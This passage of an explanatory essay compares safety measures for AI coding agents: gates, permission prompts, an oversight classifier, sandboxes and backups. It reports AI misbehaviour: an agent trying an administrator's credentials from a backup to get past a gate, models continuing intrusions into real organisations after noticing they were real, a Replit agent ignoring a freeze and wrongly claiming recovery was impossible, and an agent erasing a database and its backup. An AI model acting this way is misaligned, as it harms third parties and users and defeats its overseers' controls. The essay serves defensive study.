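*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with enforced ones for four coding agents. With a neutral instruction file and no technical barrier, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. In other runs, a software gate blocked forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent made seven requests that the gate blocked and tried several sets of login details, including an administrator's from a backup file, before reporting that it was blocked. There were too few crossings for the study's preset analysis to reach a verdict on any comparison. But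 the gate worked regardless of what the agent had learned, which a written rule can't guarantee.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model had to break into fictional computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

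This fits the idea of a missing hazard well for most of each run. In a sealed exercise, every computer within reach is a legitimate target, and there is no third party to harm. Such exercises deliberately include realistic details, so a real company's system could look just like a simulated one. The prompt made things worse by ruling out the correct explanation.

The prompt set no limits on where to search, so the models did not ignore instructions. They also knew about the harm. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay", but it was wrong about where it was.

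The readings diverge once the models had evidence that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did with the evidence | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued | Noticed but did not stop |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered the possibility, then argued itself back into believing in a simulation | Did not accept what it had noticed |
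| An internal research model | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped | Noticed late, then acted correctly |

Even the first row is a little unclear, because in two of its four runs Opus 4.7 decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and finds the newest model's behaviour encouraging. As the models' developer, it has an interest in this interpretation, though it also warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. It concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

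A later incident suggests that the false prompt is not a complete explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August report from the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems they were allowed to attack. The experiment by Qu and colleagues also suggests this. But the prompt writers believed there was no internet connection, so they saw no need for such a list.

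### Permission prompts and approval by habit

Many coding agents apply default caution by asking for permission before they run a command, but people nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

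In an experiment described in the later article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

In the earlier formula for a robot that asks a person about lava, the testers' average miss rate of 86.4 per cent gives asking a score of −8.8, barely better than the −9 for crossing without asking. At the 95 per cent miss rate of long sessions, asking scores −9.3, so the robot would do better not to ask. The testers were working on a practice project and had nothing to lose, so people may well be more careful with their own files.

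Permission prompts interrupt work even when people read them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions without these prompts. Users also switch prompts off. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

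Developers have reason to discourage agents from asking needless questions, and one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a way of avoiding work. Users may pay more attention if agents ask less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single commands, although people reject plans for many reasons other than safety.

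### Letting a second model decide

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews risky types of action before the agent carries them out. The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

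Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Human reviewers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, and both missed another 110. Adding the reviewers would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, letting through 17 per cent of the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

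All these figures come from the company that sells the product. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review because version control can undo them. The difference between 17 and 81 per cent shows how much such a rate depends on the choice of cases.

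A classifier may help with hazards that the agent's own safety training left out, since it has its own rules and pretraining. But it can't recognise a danger that depends on facts it doesn't have, such as whether a folder about to be deleted has a backup. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that risky actions may get through if there isn't enough information about the user's environment.

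### Sandboxes, dry runs and backups

A *sandbox* confines an agent to part of a computer. OpenAI says that, by default, its sandbox for Codex blocks network access and limits edits to the user's current project. Because the sandbox doesn't rely on a list of dangerous commands, it also protects everything outside the project from hazards that nobody foresaw. The agent can still do damage inside the project. The protection also fails if the sandbox has a gap, as happened with Anthropic's open internet connection, and users lose it if they grant full access to get a job done.

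A *dry run*, which lists what a command would do without doing it, helps catch wrong targets. A list of the virtual machines to be wiped would have shown that none was on the user's list, and a simple program could have made that comparison. A dry run is less useful when the target's name does not reveal the danger. A list of files to delete would include ".env.old", but someone would still have to realise that it was the only copy.

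A backup can protect data from a danger that nobody recognised in advance. The database at Replit was recovered even though the agent had ignored the freeze and then said recovery was impossible. However, this protection depends on the agent being unable to destroy the backup as well. Qu and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased a company's production database and its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

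An agent can also take the reversible step first, for instance by moving a folder to the bin and emptying the bin a week later. This takes extra storage and time, and conflicts with some tasks. For example, files left in the bin don't free up disk space for a user who needs it today.

Money transfers and messages are harder to undo. *SafeToolBench* (2025) therefore tests whether a model can judge a tool call before it runs, based on the user's instruction, the tool and the combination of the two. A mail program can still allow some reversal by holding each message for ten minutes before sending it, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake.
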